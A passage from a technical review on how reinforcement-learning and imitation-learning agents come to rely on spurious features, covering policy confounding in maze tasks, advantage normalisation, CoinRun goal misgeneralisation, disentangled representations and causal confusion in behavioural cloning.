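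For the full test, Brown and Young added agents trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They measured the gap between predicted and actual choices with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. On training histories not used to fit the model, it scored 0.153, against 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that considered only the last goal scored 0.207, and one that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.155, so including the earlier goal improved the predictions a good deal, but including the order helped little on average. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than guessing did.

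### How far prediction goes

Brown and Young had to fit S to the behaviour of similar agents, all with the same kind of network and the same algorithm, because the method does not derive the strength of each feature from the pixels or the architecture. They trained each agent with only one seed. Since seeds mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the method is better evidence about tendencies across many agents than about the outcome of a particular training run.

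When one feature is far more available than the other, the gradient argument predicts which one a network will use without any such fitting. A new network with small initial weights, trained only on the eight optimal-trajectory states of the coloured grid, should usually rely on colour. When the difference is smaller, intuition is unreliable. Few people would have guessed that agents would choose a cross over red but red over a diamond, or that one agent might treat "yellow" as brightness in the green channel and another as brightness in the red channel.

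The prediction is also less certain for the PPO agents that Weltevrede and colleagues trained on the grid, because the agents' early data were more varied. If what the agents learned about position early in training persisted, as early goals did in Brown and Young's mazes, that might partly explain why PPO's success on white backgrounds was inconsistent.

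## How a policy creates spurious correlations by settling into a routine

In the coloured grid, Weltevrede and colleagues chose which background went with which starting arm, and the optimal policy left that pairing intact. An agent can also create a correlation that its environment does not contain, by always responding to the same situation in the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this effect policy confounding and defined it mathematically.

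### The Frozen T-Maze

The paper's main example is a corridor with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. In the starting square, the agent observes a green or purple signal. Reaching the goal of that colour gives a reward of 1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent observes its location throughout but the signal only at the start. It can remember the signal because its policy network receives a stack of recent observations.

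An agent that wanders through the corridor at random has to remember the signal, since its location is unrelated to which goal is correct. Suppose it then learns two shortest routes, and takes the upper one after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal. Whenever it is on the upper route, the signal must have been green. The agent can now forget the signal after its first move and choose the goal by location alone.

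| Route | Signal was green | Signal was purple |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Green goal is correct | Never occurs (purple goal would be correct) |
| Lower | Never occurs (green goal would be correct) | Purple goal is correct |

The signal determines the correct goal in all four cells, but the route does so only in the two that occur. The environment draws the signal at random, so the correlation between signal and location comes entirely from the agent's first move. The correlation also depends on which optimal policy the agent learns, because the maze has several equally short routes. If the agent's two routes share a square beyond the start, the agent still needs the signal there.

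Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and evaluated them in a copy with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the upper route slide to the lower one, and vice versa, but does not change which goal is correct. An agent that chooses its goal by location will therefore head for the purple goal after a green signal.

The slide is equivalent to two moves down or two moves up, which the agent could have made itself in the original maze. The ice puts the agent on an unusual path through familiar parts of the maze. Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalisation" for acting well on such paths.

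They illustrate the idea with an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with a copy. The printer room was already part of its training, so this is a different kind of test from a wet floor or a request for a glass of water, which the robot never trained on.

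### Which variables the agent can drop

The theory treats a state as a list of variables. In the T-Maze, these are all the locations, signals and actions so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. An agent that relies on Φ can't distinguish two states that differ only in the variables Φ drops.

A representation is Markov if the dropped variables make no difference to what happens next. For all states s and s′ and every action a, it must satisfy

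- R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)
- Σ T(s″ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

where R is the reward, T is the probability of moving from one state to another, and the sum runs over every state s″ that looks the same as s′ under Φ. In words, states that look the same must give the same reward for the same action, and must lead with the same probabilities to states that look the same.

A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any variable would break one of these conditions. In the T-Maze, the initial signal and the current location form a minimal representation. A variable that belongs to no minimal representation, such as the agent's location three steps ago, is superfluous.

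The conditions cover all states, including those that a trained agent never visits. Suau and colleagues therefore define a weaker version for a policy π. A representation is π-Markov if it satisfies both conditions in the states that π visits, for the actions that π takes there. Under the optimal policy described above, location alone is π-Markov from the first move onwards. If a policy keeps the agent in its starting square, even a representation with no variables is π-Markov, because the same thing happens at every step.

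Proposition 1 of the paper shows that an agent following its policy's routine never needs to keep more variables than a minimal representation does, and sometimes needs fewer. A simpler representation takes less memory and less data to learn, but it can cause problems when the agent leaves its routine.

### Conditioning and intervening

An agent with the optimal policy goes to the green goal only after a green signal, so its reward on arrival is always 1. If we select only the episodes in which it arrives there, we are conditioning on its location.

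Now suppose an experimenter places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal. The reward may be 1 or −1. This is an intervention, which statisticians write with the operator "do". Suau and colleagues take do(Φ(s)) to mean fixing the variables that Φ keeps and considering every state that shares those values, including states the policy never visits.

A policy π confounds a representation Φ if conditioning and intervening give different answers for some states s and s′ and some action a. Either the rewards differ,

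R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or the transitions do,

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither affects the other. For example, if sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment, hospital records can link that treatment with a high death rate. In the T-Maze, the location at the end of the corridor does not affect which goal is correct. The two are correlated because the policy chose its first move based on the signal, and that move determined every later location.

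Let F* be the variables in a minimal representation, and F^π the variables in some π-Markov representation Φ^π. By Theorem 1, if F^π ⊂ F* for some state, meaning that F^π omits at least one variable of F* and adds none, then π confounds Φ^π. So whenever a routine lets the agent drop a variable that the full task requires, the agent's simpler representation depends on a correlation that its own policy produced.

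The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that π does not confound Φ^π. Then conditioning and intervening always give the same result, so the rewards and transitions that Φ^π predicts hold in every state that looks the same, whether or not π visits it. Φ^π would then be a Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal one, which is impossible.

A routine can also make an otherwise unnecessary variable useful. By Proposition 2, a π-Markov representation from which no variable can be dropped can still contain a superfluous one, so that F^π \ F*_∪ ≠ ∅, where F*_∪ collects the variables of all the minimal representations. The paper's example is a clock in a deterministic maze with a fixed start, where an agent that always makes the same moves could work out its location from the time alone.

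These results show what an agent could ignore without penalty, but not that a neural network will ignore it. It is also not obvious why a network that has already learned to use the signal would stop. Suau and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Once the agent has settled into a routine, it keeps training on the same few trajectories, and nothing in them preserves what it learned about the signal under earlier policies. A lookup table would not have this problem, because updating the entry for one state leaves the entries for other states unchanged.

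### Key2Door and Diversion

Two further mazes vary the kind of variable the agent can drop. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. It observes only its location, so it has to remember whether it has been to the key. Every training episode starts near the key, so an agent that follows the optimal policy always has the key by the time it is halfway along the corridor, and it can use its location instead of remembering. In the test, the agent starts in the second-to-last square without the key, and an agent that relies on location goes straight to the door.

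Diversion is a maze task that needs no memory. The maze has two rows and seven columns, and the agent observes its row and column. The shortest path stays in the top row, so an agent that has learned this path can ignore which row it is in. In the test, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row, where it needs different actions.

Ignoring the row in Diversion is a slightly different failure from ignoring the signal in the T-Maze. In the T-Maze, the policy uses the location in place of the signal. In Diversion, it needs no substitute for the row, because the row is the same at every step of the solution path.

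### What happened in training

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in all three mazes and regularly evaluated them in both the original and the altered versions. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

In each maze, PPO's return in the altered version first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one path. The initial rise means that the agents had once learned behaviour that worked outside their usual path. A policy that had never encountered the other states would have scored badly from the beginning.

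To check whether the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues took the observations that a PPO agent received in the T-Maze and changed only the remembered signal, from green to purple. They used the KL divergence to measure how much this changed the policy's action probabilities. Before training, the signal had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent chooses between the goals. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Meanwhile, the signal's effect in the starting square grew.

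The experiment on the coloured grid lacked a test like this, which shows what the policy depends on as well as whether it fails.

With a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN still performed optimally in both versions of each maze long after it had converged. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, its performance on the ice declined too. The exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps, so by step 30,000 the small buffer contained nothing from the exploratory phase. At step 100,000 the large buffer still held all the exploratory data, which made up a fifth of its contents. The protection therefore seems to come from this old data and not from anything else about DQN. If so, it should disappear once training runs long enough to push that data out of the large buffer.

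Randomness that continues throughout training can replace the old data. When Suau and colleagues kept ε at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to 0, DQN coped with the ice even with the small buffer. When they replaced PPO's actions with random ones 20% of the time, its performance on the ice no longer declined. Adding noise also helped in Diversion but was not enough in Key2Door. The noise can't be increased indefinitely, because with enough of it the best policy for the noisy environment is no longer the best one for the original.

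### Why subtracting the average changes what the agent learns

PPO's failure depends partly on a detail of how it weights its data. PPO is one of the policy gradient methods, which weight each action the agent took by how well it turned out. One possible weight is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The usual choice is the advantage,

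A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state under the current policy, or the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes there. Subtracting it does not change the gradient on average. The standard reason for doing so is that it makes estimates from a limited sample less noisy.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that the advantage also counteracts policy confounding. Suppose the agent relies on a representation Φ that lumps several states together. Its value estimate is then an average over all of those states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Suau proves that the advantage equals

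A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is this state-action pair's share of all the pairs that Φ groups together, and Q̃ is the weighted average Q-value of the other pairs. The more common a pair is, the smaller the first factor, because a pair that makes up most of an average cannot be far from that average.

Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key. The only actions are left and right, and square 6 is next to the door. Suppose the agent attends only to its location. Going right from square 6 has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. The advantages, however, depend on how often the policy takes the best action:

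| Probability of the best action | Visits to square 6 with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The formula reproduces the first row. With a probability of 0.5, going right with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of what the agent does in square 6, and the other pairs have an average Q-value of 0.477. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

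When an agent trains on Q-values, each time it goes right with the key, it gets an update of weight 1 towards going right, even if it almost always does so already. The network uses many of the same parameters whether or not the agent has the key, so these updates can also make the agent go right without it. In the rare cases where the agent does go right without the key, the update has weight 0 and doesn't correct the habit. With advantages, the update for going right with the key nearly vanishes as the policy improves, and the update for going right without it strongly discourages that action.

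The choice matters because a batch of training data may contain only visits with the key. It would not matter if every update followed the exact gradient. The table also suggests why noise had so little effect in Key2Door. If there are two actions and a random one replaces the agent's choice 20% of the time, an otherwise optimal agent still takes the best action 90% of the time. It then has the key on about 999 of every 1,000 visits to square 6. In the T-Maze, however, a couple of random moves can take the agent from one route to the other.

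Suau tested the argument in the three mazes with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, again over 10 seeds. PPO agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and the altered mazes, while those trained with Q-values did badly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results. Larger batches helped the agents with Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, as expected if their batches had been missing the rare states, but made little difference in the T-Maze. In Diversion, an agent trained on Q-values was ignoring its row after 10,000 steps, while one trained on advantages still used it.

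### Breaking a habit or never forming one

In the T-Maze, agents with Q-values ended up taking the same route every time for a given signal, while agents with advantages kept using a variety of equally short routes. When the routes for different signals overlap, the agent's location no longer reveals the signal, so the agent has to remember it. The advantage may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the agent from settling into a routine, and less by giving extra weight to rare states.

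Earlier research makes this plausible. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines, the quantities an algorithm subtracts from the return, while keeping the noise in the gradient equal. Agents were more likely to repeat actions they had already chosen when the baseline was smaller, which the paper calls committal behaviour, and more likely to try others when it was larger. Training on raw Q-values is like using a baseline of zero, which is small when most returns are positive.

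*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the committal rate, which is defined by supposing that the agent samples the same action a forever. The rate is the largest α for which t^α × (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded, where π_t(a) is the probability of the action after t updates. For example, the rate is 1 if the total probability of the other actions shrinks like 1/t, and 2 if it shrinks like 1/t². A high rate means that a run of similar experiences can quickly make the policy almost deterministic.

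One could separate the two explanations by forcing both kinds of agent to use the same fixed routes and checking which forgets the signal, but Suau did not run this comparison. The theorem also assumes that the Q-value comes at least partly from observed returns. If a network that relies on Φ estimated the Q-value instead, the formula would no longer hold in its present form. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

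### Normalising the advantages

This seems to contradict the original experiments, where PPO failed even though it uses advantages by default. Suau's explanation is that most implementations normalise the advantages, subtracting the batch mean from each one and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

An agent that goes right 90% of the time might collect a batch that consists only of visits to square 6 with the key. Going right has an advantage of 0.006, and going left has an advantage of −0.044. Their mean over the batch is 0.001 and their standard deviation is 0.015, so after normalisation the advantages are about 0.33 and −3. Normalisation increases the weight on going right more than fiftyfold, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn from these samples.

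Dividing the advantages in a batch by a single number does not change their relative sizes, so a rare visit without the key would still stand out if the batch contained one. But normalisation stops the updates from shrinking as the agent approaches its routine. In Suau's experiments, PPO performed poorly in the altered Key2Door maze with normalised advantages and well without normalisation. This supports the explanation for PPO's earlier failure, though the 2025 mazes differed in details such as the visible key.

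Switching normalisation off could worsen performance elsewhere. In the training of language models, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that doing so gave a similar training reward and better results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems used for validation. Its explanation is much the same as Suau's, that normalisation inflates the small advantages that remain when the policy is close to optimal. *SeeUPO* (2026) found the opposite for language-model agents on multi-step tasks, which averaged 47.1% across two benchmarks without normalisation and 60.8% with it. Neither paper tested agents on detours from their usual paths, so these results concern the change's effect on general performance, not on policy confounding.

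### Beyond purpose-built mazes

Suau and colleagues designed their mazes to expose policy confounding, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings. Some results from larger systems are consistent with the idea but do not confirm it.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict rewards and values and uses the predictions to plan ahead. In agents trained on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, the predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the data. Suau cites this as evidence of policy confounding. The accuracy could also have fallen because the data included few unusual actions, even if the model had learned no misleading correlation.

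Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent case from drone racing in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*. They used PPO to train each policy on a single racetrack, then added a gate to one track, directly on the drone's usual path. The drone had no need to change course, but it passed through the gate, became unstable and crashed. A policy trained on another track turned the wrong way on a new one, because its training track had required that turn. Green and colleagues conclude that such policies memorise one sequence of observations and actions.

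The extra gate tests more than out-of-trajectory generalisation. The policy observes the positions of the next two gates, so adding a gate also gave it observations that it could not have received on the original track. The crash shows that the policy was competent only in a narrow range of situations, but we cannot tell from it which feature the policy relied on.

### The coloured grid as a case of policy confounding

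In the coloured grid, the agent's position determines all rewards and transitions, so no minimal representation includes colour. Colour is superfluous in the sense of Proposition 2. On the optimal trajectories, however, the agent can choose the best action from colour alone.

The definitions do not fit the grid perfectly, because they are about predicting rewards and transitions, and colour alone does not do that. On a blue background, going down earns 0 from the end of the northern arm and 1 from the square next to the goal. Conditioning and intervening still give different average rewards. Under the optimal policy, half of the downward moves on blue earn a reward, but if an experimenter put the agent in each of the eight blue squares in turn and made it go down, only one of the eight moves would earn a reward.

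More fundamentally, the tests differ in whether any path could reach the tested state. An equivalent of the ice would be a slippery patch that moved the agent from the northern arm to the eastern arm on a blue background. This out-of-trajectory test would produce one of the swapped combinations of arm and colour described earlier. Weltevrede and colleagues instead tested a colour that no path could have produced. An agent that had memorised every reachable state would pass the slippery-patch test but could still fail the colour test.

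Weltevrede and colleagues call policy confounding "complementary" to their own account, but say it is unclear how out-of-trajectory generalisation relates to reachable and unreachable contexts. The iced T-Maze leads the agent through reachable states. The original Key2Door is harder to classify because an agent can stand next to the door without the key during training, but the state in that version is the whole history of locations, and no training history can begin next to the door.

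## Other shortcut features, sorted by where the correlation comes from

In the coloured grid, training on every reachable state breaks the link between colour and action. This doesn't work for every shortcut feature. It works only if the feature points to the wrong action in some reachable state, and whether such a state exists depends largely on what created the correlation:

| What creates the correlation | Example | Reachable state that would break it |
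|---|---|---|
| The agent's own routine | A game's timer shows how far the agent has got | The same time on the timer, but a different place |
| The design of the levels | A coin always lies at the end of the level | None, if the coin is always against the end wall |
| The mix of training contexts | Long poles are usually green | A long blue pole, if training includes any |
| A demonstrator's earlier actions | The brake light is on while the driver brakes | The brake light on, with a clear road ahead |

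Most of the studies below date from 2017 to 2023 and used small networks, but the states that exploration could reveal do not depend on network size.

### Signs of progress

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

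When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The gains are small compared with the gap between these scores and 5,000, although the scores are not strictly comparable with that figure because test episodes began at various points in the levels. The scoreboard was probably only one of several things the agents had overfitted to.

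Exploration would stop the timer from being a reliable guide to the agent's location, because an agent that sometimes stops or turns back reaches the same place at different times. The clouds, however, move backwards as the character moves forwards. If their position depends only on the character's, they would still indicate its location in a training level, whatever the agent does. Breaking that link would require more training levels, with the same clouds above different obstacles.

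Song and colleagues also built a linear model of this second kind of feature. The agent observes the state s in two forms, W_c s and W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each one. Both preserve all the information in s, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ are identity matrices. If the optimal action is Ps, then in a single training level the policy

a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s)

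is optimal in every state, for any α. In a new level with a different matrix W_θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P W_θᵀW_θ′ s, which is usually wrong. For an ordinary least-squares fit that starts from zero weights, gradient descent ends at α = 1/2, so half of the policy depends on the part that does not transfer. Visiting more states of the training level would change nothing. In the experiments, enlarging the irrelevant part of the observation widened the generalisation gap, and adding layers to the policy narrowed it.

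An agent can also locate itself by remembering what it has done. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing agents, each game began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) tested a program called the Brute, which identifies its situation by the entire history of its actions and observations. It repeats the best sequence of actions it has found, occasionally acting at random to look for a better one. It beat DQN in two of five games, scoring 6,909 against 3,501 in Asterix.

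A repeat of the experiment used "sticky" actions, where at each step the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123. Under this rule, a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action runs exactly as memorised only about once in 315 attempts.

Suau and colleagues group timers, postures and action sequences as features that can stand in for the state under a fixed policy. A timer does need the policy to be fixed, but a full action sequence determines the state under any policy if the game is deterministic and has one starting state. More exploration just gives the Brute more sequences to store. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well when only the starting state is random. They fail only if the randomness continues during the game.

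Wider training did help with posture. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot. They then started each agent in the middle of another agent's successful runs and recorded how often the robot fell. With a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had produced, while the agents that had produced those states failed from only 3.9% of them. Agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions, had a failure rate of 38.0% on the corresponding test. With a four-legged robot, failure rates were 10% or less.

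Each SAC agent kept the humanoid's upper body in its own fixed posture, so an agent that took over had to change the posture without losing its balance. This is evidence of narrow training, but it does not show that the agents used posture as a cue. They may have fallen because they had never learned what to do in an unfamiliar posture.

When Lan and colleagues began about 90% of an SAC agent's training episodes in states from 16 other agents' runs, its failure rate fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. These states were all reachable, because the other agents had reached them from the ordinary starting positions. With states from only one other agent, the failure rate rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the SAC agent overfitted to that agent's runs.

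Another method, which needed fewer resources, restarted each agent from promising states in its earlier runs, favouring those with the lowest current estimated return. This cut the failure rate to 5.8% without reducing the return in ordinary episodes. When the method chose among the stored states at random, the failure rate was 19.7%, so the benefit depended heavily on which states the agent revisited.

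### Goals that are always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. They also ran the original experiment with the yellow gem and the red line. The CoinRun agents avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

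The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs through the level often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often accidental collection happens, collected it in 55.50%.

More exploration of the original levels would probably not help. The coin is next to the end wall, and touching it ends the episode, so the agent cannot reach a training state where the coin is elsewhere. "Go right" and "go to the coin" therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour in every reachable state.

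Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and their agent could then collect the coin wherever it was placed. In such levels, an agent can run past the coin and learn to turn back. An agent that always takes the best path would not see that state, so exploration helps once the designers have made the state possible.

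A little variety in the training data does not always stop an agent from relying on a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

The same training data can also produce two shortcuts in one agent. In CoinRun, PPO's value network, the critic, gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with high value.

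In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest, which earns it a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test time, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Exploration during training could not have corrected this, because the agent can never reach a state with a surplus key in a training level. After it opens j chests in a level with k keys and 2k chests, k − j keys and 2k − j chests remain, so there are always k more chests than keys.

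### Properties that go together across contexts

The environment may also draw some combinations of properties much more often than others. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) trained agents on four simulated control tasks, each with two versions of the object the agent controlled. In one task, the agent swung up a pole on a cart, and the pole's length differed between versions. The versions needed different policies. Version A was blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, and version B was the reverse.

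Colour and version therefore shared about 0.71 bits of information. All four combinations were reachable, and weighting them equally would have removed the correlation. But the environment set the colour and version before the agent's first move, so the agent could not make the rare combinations more common by exploring.

A common remedy is a disentangled representation, in which the network encodes each property of the image in a separate feature. Many methods encourage this by making the features statistically independent. When properties such as size and colour are correlated, however, separate features for them would share information, and the method would penalise this. The network can avoid the penalty by encoding both properties in one feature, but an unusual colour then changes the feature that the policy uses for size.

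Dunion and colleagues instead minimise the conditional mutual information,

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) × log₂[ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) × p(y | z)) ]

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. It is computed with a sum for discrete features and an integral for continuous ones. Here X is one feature, Y is all the others, and Z is the previous value of X together with the previous action. If X encodes the length of the pole, its previous value already determines its present one, so colour adds no information about it. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0 even though length and colour are correlated, and the network can represent them separately without a penalty.

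The method, CMID, estimates this quantity by shuffling features between recorded steps. For each feature, it finds steps where that feature's previous value and the previous action were similar, then swaps the other features between them. If the features are conditionally independent, the shuffled examples look like real ones. A second network is trained to tell the two apart, and the image encoder is trained to make them hard to distinguish.

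The condition does not guarantee separation. A single feature that combined length and colour would also be constant throughout an episode, so it would meet the condition too. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments. These are the average returns immediately after the researchers reversed the colours:

| Task | Base algorithm | With independent features | With CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
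| Swing up a pole on a cart | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

The method that assumes independence still improved on the base algorithm in three of the four tasks, so the assumption was less damaging than expected from the argument. CMID did best in all four. Its average gain over the base algorithm was 77% across this test and another in which colour and version were unrelated. On the pole task, the researchers also tried 216 new colours, the closest equivalent to the white background in the coloured grid. The average return there was 692 with CMID and 220 without it.

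CMID increased the running time by 67%. Its performance fell when the correlation reached 99%, but remained better than the base algorithm's. Dunion and colleagues did not test a perfect correlation like the one on the grid's optimal trajectories. Separating length from colour does not determine which one the policy should use. In these experiments, the 5% of exceptions provided that information.

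### The previous action as a cue

In behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

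If the driver starts or stops braking once every 50 frames, a policy that copies the light matches the driver 98% of the time, including on recordings held back for validation. When the policy drives, however, the light comes on only if the policy itself brakes, so if it starts with the light off, it never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect by adding the previous action to the observations in five control tasks and games. The networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action improved the validation loss but lowered the reward.

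They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which one network saw the car's past positions and another did not. The network with this history predicted the expert's actions better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The correlation would disappear if an expert labelled every reachable state. The car can be on a clear road with the brake light on, where an expert would release the brake, but demonstrations of good driving contain few such states. DAgger, an established method, supplies some of the missing labels by asking the expert what to do in states that the imitator reaches.

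To ask the expert fewer questions, De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection each time. They then tried different subsets in the environment and used the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. In two of the control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Another version used the expert's answers instead of rewards. Both versions worked less well when the researchers mixed the inputs together, because hiding one number then removed parts of several variables.

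Other methods replace this search with prior knowledge or the ability to vary the starting state. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, and needs no further interaction with the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state to find which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

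### Hiding inputs, or learning which to ignore

Designers who know which inputs are spurious can remove them. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added eight inputs to the usual four. The extra inputs carried information about the best action in training but were random noise in the test. Standard PPO received all 12 inputs, while a version called CausalPPO received only the original four.

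| Pole | Standard PPO, training | Standard PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

With the heavy pole, hiding the hints reduced the training return by 144 but prevented the collapse in the test. Choosing between the agents by training return alone would have selected the one that collapsed.

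The researchers knew which inputs were spurious because they had added them. CausalPPO does not identify such inputs itself. Removing inputs would not work in the coloured grid, because the same pixels show both the background colour and the agent's position.

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) presents C-MBPO, a method that tries to learn which variables directly affect the reward and the next state. In the paper's example, an agent pulls a lever to open a door, and a light shows whether the door is open. Only the door affects the reward. C-MBPO first collects data with a random policy and uses statistical tests to estimate the direct causes of the reward and of each state variable. It then learns to predict each variable from its direct causes alone, and increasingly trains the policy on simulated experience from these predictions.

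The experiment used a numerical version of this problem, with a maximum return of about 20. C-MBPO scored 19.06 in the original environment and 19.05 when the researchers fixed the light at zero. SAC fell from 18.61 to 17.64. MBPO, which trains on simulated experience like C-MBPO but without identifying causes, fell from 18.64 to 16.96. When the researchers made the light show the opposite of the door's state, SAC scored 9.61 and MBPO 1.30. Caron and colleagues attribute MBPO's larger drop to its reward model, which had also learned the false link.

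The test is small, with only two state variables, which the agent receives as separate numbers. The method assumes that no hidden variable influences both a state variable and the outcome it appears to affect. The light was also slightly noisy, which helped. If it had matched the door exactly, both variables would have predicted the reward equally well, and no statistical test on the recorded data could have shown which one caused it.

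## When successful demonstrations are the only data

The PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze learned to use the signal before their routine made it unnecessary. An agent trained by behavioural cloning has no such early phase. It copies recorded actions, and if every recording shows an expert going straight to the goal, its training data is narrow from the start. In the coloured grid, an expert's demonstrations would contain only the eight states on the optimal trajectories.

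This rules out several remedies that worked for reinforcement learning agents. A larger replay buffer has no varied early data to preserve, and random actions can't add variety because the learner does not act during training. Keeping only successful recordings can narrow the data further, since it discards attempts in which the demonstrator strayed into unusual states. But the data do not change as the policy learns, so whoever collects them can measure a correlation before training starts and record more demonstrations to break it.

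Most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually build them on a model already trained on images and text.

### Many small datasets with little in common

Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three instead consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

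Each laboratory has its own cameras, tables and tasks. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. The look of a scene therefore reveals which sub-dataset it came from, which usually leaves only a few possible tasks.

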